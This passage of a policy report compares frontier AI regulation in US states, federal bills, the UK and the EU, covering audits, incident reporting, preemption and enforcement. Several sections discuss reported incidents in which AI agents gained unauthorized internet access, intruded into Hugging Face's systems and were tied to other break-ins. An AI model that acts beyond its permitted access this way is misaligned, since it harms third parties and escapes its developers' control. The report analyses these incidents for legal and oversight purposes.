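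SB 53 is also weak on verification. Singer and colleagues describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) finds no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The statute supports this criticism, because it requires the emergency office to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a laboratory, run a test or demand documents.

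Expertise is also scarce. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had joined California's emergency office, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI.

Finally, the fines are small. Only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue are liable, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably do more than the fines to make developers comply.

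### Auditors and private verifiers

Illinois will be the first state to require systematic checks on whether developers keep their promises. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

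The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls and say whether it substantially followed the statute's rules on frameworks and disclosure, but does not have to judge whether its framework is strict enough. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer with very low standards. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. When officials ask for the report, the developer only has to show them the redacted version, although another clause in the Act mentions unredacted copies in the state's possession.

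Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's Senate Bill 813 in 2025. As first drafted, the bill would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill does not appear to have become law.

The idea has supporters in Washington. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. Competition could encourage verifiers to develop better tests, but it could also encourage them to be lenient, because a developer can switch to another verifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could choose which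 agencies to pay to rate their mortgage securities. A verifier that had to share the cost of a disaster would be more careful, but under SB 813 the injured person would have borne more of that cost.

### Three federal bills

Congress began to consider frontier safety in detail in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. On 23 July, they introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan later revised it without Obernolte, though the two are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed by early December.

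Hashim and colleagues consider the two newest bills the strongest so far. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
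| Standards | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet standards that the government sets |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, with emergency orders available almost immediately |
| Liability | Trahan has drafted liability regardless of care | None described by Hashim and colleagues | Developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against third parties |
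| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an official could block a model, but developers would have no binding standard for judging beforehand what makes a model unacceptable. That was one of the problems with the export control order against Anthropic. The Act would still improve on the situation in June, because Congress would have granted the power openly, and courts could properly review how officials used it unless Congress repeated the exemption it made for export controls.

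Schiff's licensing system would put into law what the administration already does through requests and pressure. Its value would depend on whether the regulator could keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, argues that mandatory assessments restrain developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to assess every new model. The institute also questions the need to build an industry of private assessors from scratch. With about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team might be quicker and more independent, which favours the approach in the SAFE AI Act.

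Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would also test models before a company uses them internally. Evaluators working inside OpenAI in May might have learned of the agents' unauthorized internet access long before Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, but only if they could see security alerts as well as finished models.

Its most unusual provision would let CAISI, the Commerce office that already tests models, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The provision would give a common limit to developers, who risk breaking competition law if they agree on one privately. It would also give a small office enormous influence over the economy, so the wording of the conditions and a company's right to challenge them would matter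 a great deal.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Some delay is unavoidable because the government would need to recruit evaluators and write standards. But developers would release several more models in that time, and only the emergency power would apply to them.

A more immediate obstacle is that unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats are about to take control, which improves the prospects for hearings and votes. President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, who released an outline with Jacobs and Beyer on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

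AI companies have also drafted bills. In October, Politico published one that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

### A self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis has proposed a self-regulatory body, which would be another way to supply the expertise that agencies lack. He modeled it on FINRA, which writes rules of conduct for American stockbrokers, examines firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. FINRA's members pay for it, so it can hire specialists without waiting for Congress to fund them.

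As Ramzanali and Lenhart object, all of this depends on securities statutes and a public regulator.

| What makes FINRA effective | Where it comes from | The position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers that deal with the public must join | Federal securities law | A developer could refuse to join |
| There is a body of law to enforce | Securities statutes and decades of rules under them | No federal safety statute covers frontier development |
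| Somebody supervises the supervisor | The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties | No federal agency has this role |
| Rivals can make binding rules together | The commission's supervision gives them protection from antitrust law | An agreement among developers would have no such protection |

Courts have recently made public supervision of private regulators more important. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision, because a private body may not use government power unsupervised. A private AI regulator with the power to stop a release would face the same challenge unless a public agency could make the final decision.

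The industry's small size could also make it hard for an AI body to discipline its members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can discipline any of them without endangering its budget. An AI body would have perhaps half a dozen important members, and each would pay a large share of its costs and know its staff well. Membership would also have to be compulsory, since at least one founder, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly opposes a national AI regulator.

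The objection is therefore valid, but it does not defeat the proposal. Congress could enact safety duties, put an agency in charge and let a body like FINRA do the daily inspections. That body would help carry out a new statute but could not replace one. Companies that propose such a body instead of a statute are asking for FINRA's independence without the law that justifies it.

### Preemption

Congress has argued longer about preempting state AI laws than about safety standards. In 2025 the House voted to block most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan limited preemption to new state laws on outside audits,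 incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models, leaving states most of their authority over how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. By December, none of the three leading bills would displace stronger state laws.

Supporters of preemption think developers should have one set of rules. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, urged Congress to adopt a national framework promptly, for the sake of small businesses and competition with other countries. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". OpenAI favours what it calls reverse federalism, in which states agree on similar laws and Congress then copies them into federal law, displacing the originals.

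Differences between the frontier statutes seem to have added only modest costs so far. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and almost the same definition of an incident, so a developer that prepares one report within 72 hours can send it to all three. The developer must also pay two states' fees and hire an auditor for Illinois, but a federal law with the same duties would impose those costs too. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is much stronger for the hundreds of other state proposals, covering matters such as hiring software and chatbots, which affect many more companies and have far less in common.

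The three statutes may diverge, however. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, and New York's new office can write its own rules. If one state adopted a threshold based on spending while another kept one based on computing operations, a company could qualify as a frontier developer in New York but not in California.

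State legislators have already provided a partial remedy for duplicate reporting requirements. California officials may accept a developer's compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York has a similar clause. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires comparable audits. Congress could therefore end much of the duplication without displacing state laws by passing a sufficiently strict reporting law.

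Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will remove state laws and put little in their place. According to ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI said of the Great American AI Act that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt so much state law. Recent history gives the fear some basis. Governor Pritzker said he signed the Illinois bill because Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar, according to the Daily Herald. If states had lost their power to act in 2025, the country would have no binding frontier safety law.

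A fair test of any federal bill is whether it replaces each protection it removes. Congress can set a floor, which is a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. A floor preserves Illinois's audits but leaves developers with some differences between state rules to manage. A ceiling makes the rules uniform but fixes them at whatever level Congress can agree on, and Congress rarely revises a technology statute soon after passing it.

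Federal preemption may have its largest effect outside the frontier statutes, on lawsuits against developers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on medical devices. It held that the word covered lawsuits as well as statutes, so patients could not sue under state law over the design of a device that federal regulators had approved. If Congress created a licence for frontier models and displaced state requirements in similar terms, developers would argue that approval also protected them from negligence and product liability claims, even if the law never mentioned lawsuits. Families like those now suing OpenAI could then lose their cases.

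## The United Kingdom's existing regulators and the European Union's AI Act

Britain has no statute for frontier AI and relies on its existing regulators, while the European Union passed a broad AI statute in 2024. Comparing the two is useful but cannot isolate the effect of the statute, because the EU has more than six times as many people, its main enforcement powers over frontier developers are only a few months old, and most of the companies concerned are American.

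### Britain's decision to rely on its regulators

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, rejecting both a general AI law and a new AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions and get redress. The medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software, for example, and the financial regulator with automated lending. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty for regulators to take account of them, but postponed it.

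Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

The UK's regulators have used their existing powers on AI. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, issued a preliminary notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The ICO thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children. Snap wrote a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. The medicines regulator runs a sandbox for AI medical devices. The competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation. These are sensible uses of existing law, but each regulator dealt with a product or a deal in its own field, and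 none had the job of deciding whether OpenAI's underlying model was safe.

British regulators can also struggle to reach foreign companies. The ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition firm, about £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview argued that British data protection law did not cover its work for foreign police forces, and won before a tribunal in 2023. A higher tribunal reversed most of that ruling in October 2025, more than three years after the fine.

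The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined gaps in this system in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). It commissioned a legal analysis from AWO, a data rights agency, which studied hypothetical cases of people harmed by AI at work, in lending and in dealings with the state. For each case, the lawyers considered whether the law required anyone to prevent the harm, whether a regulator was likely to enforce it, and whether the victim could realistically obtain redress. They found that protection was often inadequate. Large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, had no regulator of their own, and people often could not tell that an AI system had made the decision that harmed them. The institute also warned against a bill that would relax limits on automated decisions. That bill failed, but Parliament relaxed the limits through a separate act in 2025.

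These hypothetical cases cannot show how often people go unprotected, and they concern the use of AI, not its development. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have since examined development. *Guardrails for growth*, their November 2026 report, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Officials have no statutory right to examine a model, developers have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a release. The list also includes weak controls on what companies do with models before releasing them.

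### Grok and the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines. In January 2026 users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were asking its Grok chatbot to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It sent X legally binding demands for information, and companies that fail to answer such demands properly can expect fines.

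The Act applied to Grok on X because X is a platform on which users share content with each other. It applied much less to the separate Grok app, as Ofcom (2026) explained in an update on 3 February.

| What the chatbot does | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Makes an illegal image that appears on a social network | The network must assess and reduce the risk, and remove the image quickly once it knows of it |
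| Answers by searching several websites or databases | The rules for search services apply |
| Makes a pornographic image in a private session | The provider must use age checks |
| Does anything else in a private session | No duty |

Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone app for creating illegal images, although it was still considering whether the app's age checks complied with the law. From 6 February it was a crime to create or request such an image of an adult without their consent. A user could then be prosecuted for requesting a deepfake from the app, but the Online Safety Act did not require the company to prevent the app from producing it.

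Ofcom's powers have brought some results. Digital Policy Alert records an audit of Grok's behaviour on X in February and March. In October Ofcom said that some users who had not verified their age had been able to see pornography on X, and that the company had since changed its systems to block it. But The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), relaying Reuters, described findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law on illegal content.

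Some of that delay protects the company, which can respond to Ofcom's provisional decision before the final one. Anthropic had no such opportunity before the American export control order in June. The coverage gap is harder to defend, because the app could make the same image whether or not anyone posted it on X. The ICO was able to open a wider case into X and xAI, covering Grok's development as well as its use, because data protection law applies to any company that processes personal data. A general statute can cover more of AI development than one written for a particular kind of website.

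The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January, also under a law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, rather than the AI Act.

### An intrusion that nobody intended

Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, would be hard to apply to an event like the Hugging Face intrusion. Section 1 requires that a person intend to get access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that this intent appears to be missing.

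Section 3 looks more promising because it covers recklessness, and because "doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, which could describe starting an AI agent. But the prosecution must prove that the person knew the act was unauthorised. As HSF Kramer points out, recklessness applies only to the resulting damage, much as in the American statute. Someone who did not know the agent would act on an outside computer therefore seems to fall outside the offence.

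Both firms wrote in late July, when OpenAI said it had not foreseen the attack. As in the United States, evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew could change the analysis. A British court would also need a link with Britain, such as a computer or a defendant there, and this intrusion involved two American companies. Mishcon de Reya suggests a possible new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm. To cover the intrusion that prompted the suggestion, Parliament would have to define "release" to include a poorly contained test.

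Data protection law is easier to apply because it does not depend on what the attacker intended. If a security failure exposes personal data, even by accident, the organisation holding the data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. But this duty falls on the victim, so officials might learn that Hugging Face had been attacked without learning that OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

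The victim could also sue, but not under the Computer Misuse Act, which creates no right to compensation. HSF Kramer thinks an ordinary negligence claim would raise fewer conceptual problems. Another route is vicarious liability, by which employers pay for their employees' wrongs even if managers knew nothing about them. No British court has yet extended it to an AI agent.

### An institute without powers

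The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British government that knows most about frontier models. Founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, it tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release. It recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on the goodwill of developers and, as the June export order showed, of the American government.

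The committee values the institute's work but says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Ministers see a risk in compulsion. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI, and opposed making independent pre-release testing a legal requirement. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

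The worry is reasonable for a country with no comparable developer, but the figures are less alarming than Reynolds's warning. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith takes this as evidence that regulation already holds Britain back, but Britain had no frontier statute, so its 7% must have other causes. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between 7% and 11%, it would have affected about one release in 25. The comparison cannot show what would happen if Britain required government testing before release, which the EU does not.

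The government has meanwhile sought some powers of its own through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 19 October they tabled an amendment on AI. Smith reads it as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world whose models a power company or data centre relies on, and to make them test those models, with penalties for refusal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim more mildly, as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stopping them recurring. Both could be right, because ministers plan to set the details later in secondary legislation, after consulting the industry.

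The bill would also require data centres and certain IT suppliers to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send fuller details within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was not yet law, and the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December. If Parliament passes the AI amendment and ministers use it, Britain will have a new legal provision for AI inside a cybersecurity act, which many of the people it affects may not notice.

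### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act is best known for its rules on uses of AI. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including those of every frontier developer.

Any company that puts such a model on the EU market must do four things:

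1. keep technical documentation, which officials can demand
2. give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
3. have a policy for obeying EU copyright law
4. publish a summary of the content used in training

Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

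The AI Act's duty to reduce risks goes further than California's duty to publish a framework and follow it, but EU legislators did not specify how safe a model must be. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail but lets each developer propose its own limits for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

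The EU has postponed parts of the Act, though not the parts that matter most to frontier developers.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | In force |
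| Duties for high-risk uses | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The delays came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026. HSF Kramer notes that the package expressly kept the timetable for general-purpose models.

Since 2 August the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, examine a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the largest fine for a single violation under any of the American state laws.

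### The first enforcement

The Commission used these powers within weeks. On 29 August its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent developers formal requests for information. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that more than 30 developers received requests and that the first request concerned systemic risk.

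In October Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. They concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and the break-ins by Anthropic's models, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office sent them after finding the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Britain's AISI could only have made another voluntary request. By mid-October the Commission had announced no finding or fine against either company. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents.

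### How the Act can miss an incident

The EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The Huxiu commentary argues that this is a structural flaw, because a company could lose control of a very capable model during testing and not have to report it.

The harm also has to be serious enough. A "serious incident" under the Act must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

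- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face intrusion does not fit this list well. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and the company said the agents had read no user records. The remaining harm is the cost of the clean-up, which is a weak example of serious harm to property. GPT-5.6 Sol had at least a limited release by then, so the Commission may be able to treat it as a model on the market if European customers had access. Its case would be much weaker for the unreleased model that also took part.

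Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks that OpenAI may have reported it without having to. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems hijacking. Euractiv notes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If a developer can report one intrusion and not another, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had to report either one, the duty leaves too much to the developer's judgment.

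Signatories to the code of practice, including OpenAI, agreed to send a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack. This wording fits July's events much better than the Act's does. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to models the Act leaves out.

California's SB 53, by contrast, covers internal models but sets a higher threshold of harm. A rule that combined coverage of internal models with a requirement to report serious intrusions, even when nobody is hurt, would have applied to the July incident without any argument about definitions.

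The EU's gap may matter less in practice, because the Commission can ask about an unreleased model if its developer already sells others in Europe. OpenAI could refuse to answer, but the same officials can fine it over its released products.

### The two approaches on the five tasks

| Task | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Regulators can compel answers in their own fields. AISI can only ask | The Commission can demand documents and access to models on the market |
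| Setting standards | Shared principles without legal force, plus each regulator's own rules | Broad legal duties, with details in a voluntary code |
| Preventing harm | No general power to stop a model | The Commission can order a model off the EU market, but has not been reported to have done so |
| Compensating victims | Ordinary tort law, with doubt about whether software is a product | The AI Act gives no right to damages. New product liability rules cover software |
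| Keeping official power reviewable | Regulators' decisions can go to a court or tribunal. Voluntary arrangements leave little to review | EU courts can review the Commission's decisions and cancel or change its fines |

For compensation, the EU's more useful measure is its new Product Liability Directive, a revision of general law that member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so families like those suing OpenAI in California would avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot is one. People injured by defective AI will not have to prove that the developer was careless, though they must still prove the defect and usually the link to their injury. The directive covers physical injury and recognised psychological harm, but not a business's losses, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. The Commission also proposed a separate directive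 on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU is better able to obtain information and prevent harm because developers cannot lawfully ignore its requests. Britain has more expertise because AISI has tested several generations of frontier models and recruited people who understand them. The EU's AI Office will need such people to judge the documents it has demanded, and a statute does not supply them. Britain could adopt compulsory powers without necessarily losing its expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic still sell their models in the EU, where the Commission can now fine them, although a market of 450 million people gives the EU more leverage than Britain would have alone.
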